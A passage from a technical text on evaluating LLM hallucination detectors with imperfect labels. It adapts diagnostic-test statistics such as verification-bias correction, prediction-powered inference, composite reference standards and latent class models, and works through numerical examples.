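Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, sets out four versions. Full imputation uses the estimated chance for everyone, as above. Mean score imputation uses the expert's verdict where there is one. Inverse probability weighting uses only the checked patients, weighted as in the earlier correction for verification bias. The doubly robust version combines the model with the weighting. For an answer that had probability $q$ of being checked, it replaces $\rho$ with

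$$\rho + \frac{D-\rho}{q}$$

if an expert checked it, where $D$ is 1 if the expert found it wrong and 0 if not. Unchecked answers keep $\rho$. Suppose experts checked one answer in five and the model gave a certain answer a 0.10 chance of being wrong. If the expert finds it wrong, its weight is 0.10 + 0.90/0.20 = 4.6, because it also stands for similar answers that nobody checked. If the expert finds it right, its weight is −0.4.

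Full imputation is biased if the model that estimates the chances is wrong. The doubly robust estimate is consistent if either that model or the checking probabilities are right, and Alonzo and Pepe recommend it. Evaluators have an advantage over doctors because they choose which answers to check and so know those probabilities exactly. A poor model then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples.

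Doctors seldom have this protection. Alonzo describes a study of 487 patients with chest pain, only 78 of whom had the definitive examination for coronary disease. An ultrasound stress test had a sensitivity of 74% among those 78, and 24% after correction. The corrected figure relies heavily on 28 patients who had the examination despite a normal stress test, 15 of whom had the disease. If doctors sent them for reasons that the study didn't record, they don't represent the other 379 patients with a normal result, and 24% is probably too low. Corrected figures for a hallucination detector would have the same problem if the evaluator let experts label whichever answers looked interesting.

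### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a similar method from machine learning, which combines a small set of true labels with a large set of predictions. In each of its applications, the confidence interval that treated predictions as true labels did not contain the correct value.

To estimate the share of wrong answers, the method adds a measured correction to the automated estimate. Suppose experts check 200 random answers out of 1,000 and find 38 wrong, while the automated labeler marked 50 of the same 200 wrong. The labeler overstated the share on these answers by 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.06. It marked 210 of the other 800 wrong, or 0.2625, so the corrected estimate is 0.2625 − 0.06 = 0.2025. The labeler's errors can depend on anything, provided the checked answers are a random sample.

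*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form, with a weight $\lambda$ on the automated labels:

$$\hat\pi = \lambda\,\bar m_{\text{unchecked}} + \left(\bar D_{\text{checked}} - \lambda\,\bar m_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the share marked wrong and $\bar D$ is the share that experts found wrong. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the expert labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the calculation above. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the best $\lambda$ for binary labels. It equals the shrinkage factor, PPV + NPV − 1, times the share of answers that nobody checked. Here that is 0.665 × 0.80 = 0.53, which gives an estimate of 0.197. If the labeler is poor, the best $\lambda$ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the expert labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula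 instead gives a poor labeler's marks a large weight, because it divides by a number near 0.

AUROC is not an average over single answers, so the original method does not cover it. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, supply a version that does. It computes three AUROCs:

$$\hat A = A_{\text{expert, checked}} + \omega\left(A_{\text{auto, all}} - A_{\text{auto, checked}}\right)$$

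Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.87 on the 200 checked answers with expert labels, 0.750 on the same answers with automated labels, and 0.733 on all 1,000 with automated labels. The checked answers were evidently slightly easier for this detector than the full set. With $\omega = 0.5$, correcting for this lowers the estimate from 0.87 to about 0.86. The data determine the best $\omega$, and with that value the estimate is never less precise than one from the expert labels alone, at least in large samples. Even if the automated AUROC is badly biased, as in the length example, the bias doesn't carry over to the estimate, because it appears in both terms in the brackets and cancels on average.

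Zou and colleagues also allow experts to check some kinds of answers more often than others, if each answer's probability of being checked is known. They show that their estimator belongs to the same family as the doubly robust ones. The automated input can be a probability instead of a verdict, and the best input is the true probability that the answer is wrong, given everything recorded about it, including the detector's score. An evaluator who has already estimated these probabilities for the weighted AUROC can therefore reuse them here. Zou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and wine ratings, so its performance on hallucination detectors is unknown.

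### How many expert labels it takes

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that automated labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the automated ones explain. In the running example, $R^2$ is 0.53 for the share of wrong answers, so the automated labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by about half. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the reduction would be about a quarter.

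Automated labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by less when estimating AUROC. Zou and colleagues' variance formula, applied to the running example with normally distributed scores, implies that the automated label and the score together explain about 40% of the variation that matters for the standard error. With 200 random expert labels among the 1,000 answers, adding the automated labels lowers the standard error from 0.033 to about 0.027, which is what about 300 expert labels would give alone. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 takes about 550 expert labels alone, or about 410 with the automated labels. If 5% of the answers were wrong, it would take about 1,850 expert labels alone.

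A validation sample of 200 can show that a measured AUROC is badly wrong, but it can't distinguish detectors whose AUROCs differ by 0.02. The evaluator can improve on a random sample by checking more of the answers marked wrong, but checking too few of those marked right makes both the corrected AUROC and the estimate of the labeler's sensitivity unstable. Cronin and Vickers showed this with simulated screening studies. In five of them, checks on people with a negative test found between zero and four missed cases, and Alonzo and Pepe's correction gave AUROCs from 0.546 to 0.857, when the true value was 0.750.

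### Evidence from model judges

Three recent papers test these corrections on model judges, but all three estimate a model's accuracy or its win rate against another model. Lee and colleagues use the Rogan-Gladen estimate, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test set and the validation sample. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 expert labels, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals computed from the raw judge labels almost never contained it, except when the true accuracy was near the value at which the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

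They also ask when the correction is better than using the expert labels alone. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity both 0.90 and unlimited judge labels, it is better only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are right. The running example, with 80% right, is just inside this range. With 95% right, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has about three times the variance of an estimate from the expert labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

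*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge, and that choosing the best $\lambda$ lowers it further. The test used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 10% of the votes as expert labels. With Rogan-Gladen, the 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost useless for a number between 0 and 1. They were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with plain prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 with the best $\lambda$. But an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 expert votes alone would be narrower still, at about 0.24 to 0.26. The judges' labels added little information because their sensitivity and specificity summed to only 1.14 to 1.46, where random guessing gives 1.

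Lee and colleagues stress that Rogan-Gladen stays valid when the validation sample comes from a test set with a different share of wrong answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. With Rogan-Gladen, a judge's error rates can therefore be measured once and reused for every answering model, but only if they are the same for each model.

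Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates can differ widely between the models it grades. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged whether each model's reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the final choice. The answer key served as the truth. The judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.094 on Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.382 on Qwen's. The gap arose mainly because the judge rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers and only 1% of Qwen's.

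| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.048 | |
| Raw judge labels | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Gemma was the better model, but it scored lower on the raw labels. If the correction uses the same error rates for both models, it divides the raw difference by 0.382, which more than doubles a difference that already has the wrong sign. Using separate error rates for each model removes the false confidence but makes the interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference gets the sign right but overstates the difference, perhaps because the questions used for the correction favored Gemma. With a judge this weak, the estimate depends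 mostly on those questions.

A check for equal error rates would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in the judge's quality included zero, and the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003. The shared correction still put Gemma 0.089 behind the other model, with an interval that excluded zero.

For AUROC, the danger of sharing error rates depends on the comparison. Two detectors scoring the same model's answers have the same labels and the same overall error rates, so Fiedler's problem doesn't arise in that form. It returns if the labeler's errors vary with the score, because high-scoring and low-scoring answers then have different error rates, as Gemma's and Qwen's did. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* suggests handling errors that vary with an answer's features by predicting the true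 label from both those features and the judge's label. Its formula has the same form as the doubly robust weight.

Comparing one detector across two answering models raises Fiedler's problem directly. If Mistral Large's errors in biology were unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 on both models would have a measured AUROC of about 0.53 on Gemma's answers and about 0.7 or a little higher on Qwen's. Correcting both with Qwen's error rates would leave most of that gap, so the evaluator needs expert labels for each model's answers.

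## Combining several labels into one reference

Expert labels are expensive, but running a second or third automated labeler costs little, so evaluators often collect several verdicts on each answer and combine them into one label by a fixed rule. Medical researchers call the result a composite reference standard. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a parasitic infection. The usual reference is a culture, which probably misses some cases, so the researchers evaluating the test counted a patient as infected if either the culture or a microscope examination was positive.

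### The "any", "all" and "majority" rules

The trichomoniasis study used the "any" rule. Applied to answers, this rule marks an answer wrong if at least one labeler does. The "all" rule marks it wrong only if every labeler does, and the "majority" rule if more than half do.

Suppose every labeler has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, and the labelers' errors are independent among answers with the same true status. With $k$ labelers, the "any" rule misses a wrong answer only if all $k$ miss it, and accepts a right answer only if all $k$ accept it:

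$$\text{sensitivity}_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-s)^k,\qquad \text{specificity}_{\text{any}} = t^k$$

The "all" rule reverses this, with sensitivity $s^k$ and specificity $1-(1-t)^k$. A majority vote of three labels has sensitivity $s^3+3s^2(1-s)$, and its specificity is the same formula with $t$ in place of $s$.

The table uses labelers with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, on a test set where 20% of the answers are wrong. The last column applies the shrinkage factor, PPV + NPV − 1, to a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85.

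| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Marked wrong | PPV | NPV | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 0.850 | 0.900 | 25.0% | 0.680 | 0.960 | 0.724 |
| Two, "any" | 0.978 | 0.810 | 34.8% | 0.563 | 0.993 | 0.694 |
| Two, "all" | 0.723 | 0.990 | 15.3% | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.809 |
| Three, "majority" | 0.939 | 0.972 | 21.0% | 0.893 | 0.985 | 0.807 |

Under the "any" rule, two labelers do worse than one. They catch nearly all the wrong answers but reject 19% of the right ones, and right answers are four times as common. The "all" rule misses more than a quarter of the wrong answers but still gives the highest AUROC, because it rejects almost no right answers.

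The "all" and "majority" rules perform almost equally well on AUROC but differ on other measures. The estimated share of wrong answers is 21% under "majority", close to the true 20%, and 15% under "all". For calibration, the better rule depends on the confidence bin. In a bin where 95% of the answers are right, "all" accepts 95.4% and "majority" 92.6%. Where half are right, "all" accepts 63% and "majority" 52%.

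The "all" rule also reduces the labeling work, since the second labeler only has to label the answers that the first one marked wrong, which are a quarter of the test set here. A labeler that takes more work per answer, such as one that searches for evidence, can therefore go second. Under the "any" rule, the second labeler only has to label the answers that the first one accepted.

When a judge returns no usable verdict, the other labeler's verdict is sometimes enough to determine the composite label. Under the "all" rule, an answer is wrong only if both labelers mark it wrong, so one "right" verdict makes the composite label "right". If the only available verdict is "wrong", the composite label is missing, and the evaluator has to rerun the judge or ask a person.

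### Why the best rule depends on the share of wrong answers

The next table keeps the same labelers and the same detector, and changes only the share of answers that are wrong.

| Truly wrong | One labeler | Two, "any" | Two, "all" | Three, "majority" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.605 | 0.574 | 0.772 | 0.722 |
| 20% | 0.724 | 0.694 | 0.809 | 0.807 |
| 50% | 0.763 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.819 |
| 80% | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.664 | 0.777 |

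If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a single labeler catches about 43 of them but also marks 95 right answers as wrong, so most of its "wrong" labels are mistakes. Requiring two labelers to agree that an answer is wrong cuts these mistakes to about 10 and still catches 36 of the wrong answers.

If 800 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the "right" labels become the less reliable ones. The "all" rule labels 222 wrong answers as right, more than the 198 right answers it labels correctly. The "any" rule labels only 18 wrong answers as right. For these labelers, "any" starts to do better than "all" when about 46% of the answers are wrong. The majority rule always does nearly as well as the best of the other rules, except when wrong answers are very rare, so it is a sensible default when the evaluator has only a rough idea of the error rate.

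Adding labelers does not always help. In a test set where half the answers are wrong, the "any" rule gives an AUROC of 0.763 with one labeler, 0.784 with two, 0.774 with three and 0.760 with four. Two labelers already find 98% of the wrong answers, so the third and fourth add mostly false alarms. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) derives the same trade-off for medical tests. Each test added to an "any" composite raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. If any test falls short of that, the composite may be no better than a single imperfect reference. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) adds that estimates based on composites change with prevalence and so may not be comparable across studies.

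Doctors often use the "any" rule, which counts a case as positive if any test is positive, because many of their reference tests, such as cultures, almost never give a false positive. Model judges often reject correct answers, so evaluators should check the judges' specificity before using the same rule.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise researchers to choose the rule before the study and, if unsure which is best, to plan in advance to repeat the analysis with other rules. They also want researchers to publish the new test's results for each combination of reference results. For a detector, this means reporting scores separately for answers rejected by both labelers, by only one, and by neither. Readers can then apply a different rule.

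### When the labelers make the same mistakes

The gains in these tables come from labelers correcting each other's errors. If all three labelers always give the same verdict, "any", "all" and "majority" all reproduce the single labeler, and the AUROC stays at 0.724. If they give one common verdict on a random half of the answers and judge the other half independently, the majority label yields an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.807 when they judge every answer independently.

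Zhang and Martinez found that reruns of one judge make nearly all the same errors. Different judges can also share many errors if they all use the same reference answers, since they may all reject a correct answer that is missing from the list.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest reducing this overlap in medicine by choosing tests that look at different biological aspects of the disease and by hiding each test's results from whoever reads the others. The equivalent for answers would be one judge that compares each answer with the reference and another that checks it against retrieved evidence, with neither shown the other's verdict. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, recommend that studies using several strongly correlated tests report the correlation between each pair and discuss dropping one.

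Evaluators can measure how much the labelers' errors overlap on a validation sample. Raw agreement is misleading because good labelers agree mostly when they are both right, so it is better to compare their errors separately on the answers experts found wrong and on those they found right. Suppose two labelers each miss 15% of the wrong answers. If their errors are independent, about 2% of the wrong answers should be missed by both, and an "any" rule, which marks an answer wrong if either labeler does, has a sensitivity of 0.98. If 10% are missed by both, the sensitivity is only 0.90.

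### When the detector helps make its own reference

Incorporation bias can arise even when the test under evaluation casts only one of several votes in a composite.

*Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis* (Luzón-García, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) compared a new blood test for urogenital schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, with two commercial tests in 56 migrants in Spain. The standard reference is microscopy, which looks for the worm's eggs in urine but misses light infections. The study's composite reference therefore counted a patient as infected if microscopy was positive or if at least two of the three tests under evaluation were positive.

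Microscopy found 24 infected patients, and the composite found 35. The composite counted the 11 extra patients as infected only because the tests under evaluation agreed. The table gives each blood test's specificity, using counts worked out from the published figures.

| Test | Against microscopy | Against the composite |
|---|---|---|
| New test (Sh-TSP-2, serum) | 24/32 = 75% | 19/21 = 90% |
| NovaLisa | 23/32 = 72% | 19/21 = 90% |
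| Rapid test (ICT) | 18/32 = 56% | 17/21 = 81% |

The new test was positive in eight patients without visible eggs. Six of them became true positives under the composite, where the new test's own result counted as one of the votes. The new test's sensitivity fell from 79% to 71% because the composite also added five patients who tested positive on both commercial tests but not on the new one.

Some of the 11 patients were probably infected, since microscopy is insensitive and the researchers examined only one urine sample from each patient. But all three tests detect antibodies, which can persist for years after treatment, so two of them can easily be positive in a patient who no longer has the disease. The composite can't distinguish current infections from past ones. Luzón-García and colleagues acknowledge that including the evaluated test in the composite could introduce bias, and point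 out that other studies have done the same.

The problem can also arise after a test is established. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* simulates the reassessment of protein 14-3-3, a marker for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Autopsy is reliable but available for only a small fraction of patients, and the composite diagnosis used for living patients already includes the marker.

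The counterpart for hallucination detectors is a consensus label in which one vote comes from the detector's own model. Suppose 20% of the answers are wrong. Detector A is a prompted model that flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives it a true AUROC of 0.75. Detector B has a true AUROC of 0.80 and no connection to the labels. The reference is the majority of three votes, two from the labelers described above and one from A.

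| Reference | Detector A (true 0.75) | Detector B (true 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of A and two labelers | 0.801 | 0.742 |
| The two labelers alone, "all" | 0.721 | 0.765 |

When A's vote is included, the worse detector scores much higher than the better one, even though the consensus label is correct on 94% of the answers. Removing A's vote makes both detectors' scores too low but ranks them correctly. An evaluator comparing several detectors has to leave all of them out of the composite, because excluding only the detector being scored would mean scoring each one against a different set of labels.

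Using a different prompt for the same model reduces the problem but may not remove it. Ielanskyi and colleagues drew their judges from a pool that included Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, some of which also wrote the answers under test. One of their detectors was P(True), so when the answering model is also a judge, it supplies both the score and one of the labels, although as a judge it also sees the reference answer. Any advantage this gave P(True) was too small to make it stand out on any of their tasks.

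### Rechecking only the disagreements

Evaluators may be tempted to save expert time with discrepant resolution (also called discrepant analysis), which here means rechecking only the answers on which the detector and the label disagree. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) illustrates the method with chlamydia data from 324 people at clinics in China and Taiwan, with an immunoassay as the new test and a cell culture as the reference.

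The two tests disagreed on ten specimens, of which seven were positive only on the immunoassay and three only on the culture. A DNA test (PCR), used as the tiebreaker, agreed with the immunoassay on four of the seven and one of the three. Discrepant analysis would not have retested the 294 specimens that both tests found negative, but this study also had PCR results for those, and two were positive.

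| Reference | Sensitivity of the immunoassay | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 20/23 = 87.0% | 294/301 = 97.7% |
| Culture, with PCR for disagreements | 24/26 = 92.3% | 295/298 = 99.0% |
| Culture or PCR positive, everyone tested | 24/29 = 82.8% | 292/295 = 99.0% |

Discrepant analysis raises the sensitivity, and the composite lowers it. Three patients account for the difference between the two estimates. Two had infections that both original tests missed, and the third was positive only on culture, which the composite always counts as an infection. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294 instead of two, the sensitivity against the composite would have been 67%, while discrepant analysis would still have given 92.3%.

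The same procedure overstates a hallucination detector's performance even if the person rechecking never makes a mistake. Suppose the labeler is the one from the running example, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.90, and the detector, like A, flags 70% of the 200 wrong answers and 20% of the 800 right ones.

| | Labeled wrong | Labeled right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 142, of which 126 are wrong | 158, of which 14 are wrong |
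| Not flagged | 118, of which 54 are wrong | 582, of which 6 are wrong |

An expert rechecks the 158 and the 118 answers, and corrects 14 labels in the first group and 64 in the second. The other two groups keep their labels. They contain 16 right answers that the detector flagged and the labeler rejected, and 6 wrong answers that both accepted. These 22 label errors all count in the detector's favor. Its AUROC rises from 0.666 on the original labels to 0.780, above the true 0.75. The same rechecking procedure would raise the AUROC of a detector that flags half the answers at random from 0.50 to 0.57.

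The corrected figure is closer to the truth than the original one, as can also happen in medicine. But the correction makes the comparison with other detectors worse. Detector B, whose true AUROC is 0.80, scores 0.700 on the original labels and 0.775 on the corrected ones. Rechecking moved A from behind B to slightly ahead of it, because A's disagreements determined which labels the expert corrected.

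A fallible tiebreaker can distort the results more, particularly if it makes the same kind of errors as the detector. If the tiebreaker is a second judge that always agrees with the detector, every disagreement disappears and the detector's AUROC is 1.

Medical statisticians firmly oppose re-evaluating the reference only where it disagrees with the test. Alonzo and Pepe object that this makes the reference depend on the results of the test it is supposed to measure, and they cite several analyses showing that it overestimates sensitivity and specificity even with a perfect tiebreaker. Naaktgeboren and colleagues say the method can lead only to overestimates, and they strongly discourage it.

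Alonzo and Pepe instead propose retesting a random sample of the culture-negative specimens that were positive on the new test and another of those that were negative, and weighting the results as in the correction for verification bias. Specimens with a positive culture need no retest, because the composite counts them as infected anyway. In the chlamydia data, retesting only half of the specimens that were negative on both original tests would have increased the standard error of sensitivity by 15%. The labeler in the hallucination example makes errors in both directions, so the evaluator would have to spread the 276 expert checks over all four groups. Weighting the results in the same way would then remove the bias in favor of A.

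### Averaging AUROC over judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues use several judges, compute a detector's AUROC on each judge's labels, and then average the AUROCs. Averaging the labels instead would give each answer the share of judges that labeled it correct, and one would have to apply a threshold to that share before computing an AUROC. A threshold of one half is a majority vote, which also needs a rule for ties when the number of judges is even.

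With a single judge, the standard deviation could reach 0.04. Averaging over four judges halved it, and the benefit of adding more shrank after about ten. Judging all the answers cost only about $40.

These figures measure only how much the average depends on which judges the evaluator used. For each dataset and answering model, Ielanskyi and colleagues collected 14 AUROCs, one per judge call, and repeatedly drew some of them at random with replacement. Whatever the judges are like, the standard deviation of an average of $n$ draws falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging four draws halves it. Ten draws reduce a standard deviation of 0.04 to about 0.013, and 14 reduce it to about 0.011. The result would be the same if every judge had the same bias.

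Averaging AUROCs across judges does not remove the shrinkage caused by label errors. If 20% of answers are wrong and each judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 has a measured AUROC of 0.724 on average against any one judge. The mean over a hundred such judges has the same expected value. Using the majority label of three judges raises the AUROC to 0.807 if their errors are independent, because voting corrects individual labels before the AUROC is computed. For a similar reason, Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise against averaging accuracy over separate reference tests and recommend combining the tests instead.

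Neither averaging nor majority voting removes errors that the judges share. If every judge wrongly rejects the same long answers, a detector that only measures length gets the same inflated AUROC from each judge, from their average and from their majority label.

AUROCs computed against each judge's labels are still worth reporting alongside the majority-label result, because they show whether the ranking of detectors depends on the judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the questions on which their judges disagreed most, and suggest excluding problematic ones from the evaluation. Having an expert label these questions is safer than dropping them, since detectors may also struggle on ambiguous questions. The choice of questions must not depend on any detector's scores, and a random sample of the labels on which the judges agree still needs checking.

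A majority vote works best when the judges are about equally good. Suppose one judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and two others have 0.75. Their errors are independent, and 20% of the answers being judged are wrong. A detector whose true AUROC is 0.85 scores 0.785 against the good judge's labels alone and 0.751 against the majority vote. The average of its AUROCs against the three judges separately is 0.677. Some medical composites give a more reliable test extra weight, but to do this with judges, the evaluator needs to know which judge is more reliable, and by how much.

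## Estimating accuracy with latent class models

A latent class model estimates each labeler's accuracy from the labelers' votes, without expert labels. It treats the true status of every answer as an unobserved (latent) variable and estimates the share of wrong answers and the labeler error rates that best explain how often the labelers agree. Medical researchers have used such models for decades to study diseases that have no gold-standard test. The simplest version assumes that the labelers' errors are independent given an answer's true status, which is often untrue of language models.

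### How agreement reveals accuracy

In the last majority-vote example, judge A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, judges B and C have 0.75, their errors are independent, and 20% of the answers are wrong. An evaluator who knows none of this can still see that B and C each mark 35% of the answers wrong. Both would mark the same answer wrong in 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of cases if their verdicts were unrelated. They do so in 16.25%, an excess of 0.040. The excess is 0.072 when A is paired with either B or C.

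Under conditional independence, two labelers agree more often than chance only because both respond to the answer's true status. If $\pi$ is the prevalence and $J$ is a labeler's sensitivity + specificity − 1, the excess for labelers $i$ and $j$ is

$$e_{ij}=\pi(1-\pi)J_iJ_j$$

Dividing A's excess with C by B's excess with C leaves $J_A/J_B$ = 0.072/0.040 = 1.8. The true values are 0.90 and 0.50, so the votes have identified the better judge. The three-way pattern gives the prevalence. If $T$ is the average product of the three labelers' deviations from their own mean vote,

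$$\frac{1-2\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}=\frac{T}{\sqrt{e_{AB}\,e_{AC}\,e_{BC}}}$$

Here $T$ is 0.0216 and the right-hand side is 1.5, which gives $\pi$ = 0.20. The error rates follow from there.

In practice, researchers fit everything at once by maximum likelihood. Let $y_j$ be 1 if labeler $j$ marks the answer wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ and $t_j$ be its sensitivity and specificity. The probability of a pattern of three votes is

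$$P(y_1,y_2,y_3)=\pi\prod_{j=1}^{3}s_j^{y_j}(1-s_j)^{1-y_j}+(1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{3}t_j^{1-y_j}(1-t_j)^{y_j}$$

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the answers. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* gives the same expression for any number of tests and warns that all the tests must measure the same condition. A judge that checks faithfulness to a reference and a judge that checks factual correctness would not meet this requirement.

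Three labelers can produce eight vote patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of them are free. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two labelers give only three free frequencies for five unknowns. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of 93 wound samples, had this problem. Several sets of error rates fitted the data equally well with two tests, so the study relied on a model with three.

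Even with three labelers, there is always a second solution that swaps the two classes. In the example, the second solution implies that 80% of the answers are wrong and that every judge does worse than guessing. Evaluators rule it out by assuming that each labeler's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

### Two labelers and two test sets

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two labelers are enough if they label two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three free frequencies, which gives six frequencies for estimating six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. For hallucination detection, the populations could be an easy and a hard set of questions.

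The two prevalences must differ because the method estimates accuracy from how each labeler's share of "wrong" labels changes between populations. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of schistosomiasis in African livestock, planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations. The observed prevalences were similar, so the study combined the two groups and relied on prior information about one of the tests instead.

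The design also assumes that each labeler has the same error rates in both populations. Suppose two labelers have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on a set where 20% of the answers are wrong. On a second set, where half are wrong, their specificity drops to 0.80. The Hui-Walter method then estimates a sensitivity of 0.81, a specificity of 0.93, and prevalences of 26% and 65%. These estimates reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so the error cannot be detected from the data. Using two answering models as the populations is especially risky, since Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ widely between the models it grades.

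### One round of the Dawid-Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene published the usual fitting method in 1979. It alternates between estimating the labelers' error rates from provisional labels and using those rates to update the labels. The table shows one round for judges A, B and C on 1,000 answers, using the expected number of answers for each vote pattern.

| Marked wrong by | Answers | Majority vote | Chance of being wrong after one round | True share wrong |
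|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 109.4 | wrong | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A and one other | 86.2 | wrong | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| B and C | 53.1 | wrong | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| A only | 34.4 | right | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| B only or C only | 288.8 | right | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Nobody | 428.1 | right | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The round starts with the majority vote, which labels 248.75 answers wrong. A marked 195.6 of these wrong, so its provisional sensitivity is 0.79, and its provisional specificity is 0.95. The figures for B and C are 0.83 and 0.81.

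The second step applies Bayes' rule to each pattern. The provisional odds that an answer is wrong are 248.75/751.25 = 0.331. When only B and C reject the answer, A's acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.21/0.95 = 0.224, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.83/0.19 = 4.30. The odds become 0.331 × 0.224 × 4.30² = 1.37, or a probability of 0.58. The next round re-estimates the error rates using these probabilities as fractional labels. Further rounds slowly move the estimates toward the true values.

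Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write the final decision as a weighted vote, in which a labeler's weight is

$$w=\ln\frac{s\,t}{(1-s)(1-t)}$$

With the true error rates, A has a weight of 5.89, and B and C have 2.20 each. An answer counts as wrong when its total exceeds 6.53, which requires A and at least one of B and C to reject it. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.809 against these labels, compared with 0.785 against A's labels alone and 0.751 against the majority vote.

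### Adding the detector

The simplest way to include a detector is to choose a threshold and treat "flagged" as another vote. The model then estimates the detector's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, and repeating this at other thresholds gives an ROC curve. The detector can serve as the third test when only two labelers are available.

The votes show how this works. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Among the answers that A, B and C all reject, 97.7% are wrong, so the detector flags 68.9% of this group. Among the answers that they all accept, it flags 20.1%. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of wrong and right answers it flags, then

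$$0.977a+0.023b=0.689,\qquad 0.0015a+0.9985b=0.201$$

Solving the two equations gives back 0.70 and 0.20.

A continuous score needs no threshold. The evaluator multiplies the first term of the likelihood by $f_1(x)$, the distribution of scores among wrong answers, and the second by $f_0(x)$, their distribution among right ones. The two distributions determine AUROC. If both are normal, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$,

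$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Normal curves suit semantic entropy badly because it gives many answers a score of exactly 0, so a table of frequencies would be safer.

All of these methods assume that the detector's score is independent of the votes, given the truth. But an error that every labeler catches is probably obvious, so the detector may also catch it more easily. If the detector above flags 80% of the wrong answers that all three judges reject, its estimated sensitivity from the two unanimous groups will be about 0.80 instead of 0.70. A continuous score can also change what the classes mean. If the score depends strongly on answer length, the best-fitting classes may partly separate long answers from short ones. It is therefore safer to estimate the labelers' error rates first,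 without the detector.

### When the judges share a blind spot

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and three judges each catch all of them. Because of a shared flaw, all three also mark the same 80 correct answers as wrong. The evaluator sees 280 unanimous "wrong" verdicts and 720 unanimous "right" ones. A latent class model that assumes conditional independence estimates that 28% of the answers are wrong and that all three judges are perfect. Each judge actually has a specificity of 0.90 and a PPV of 0.714.

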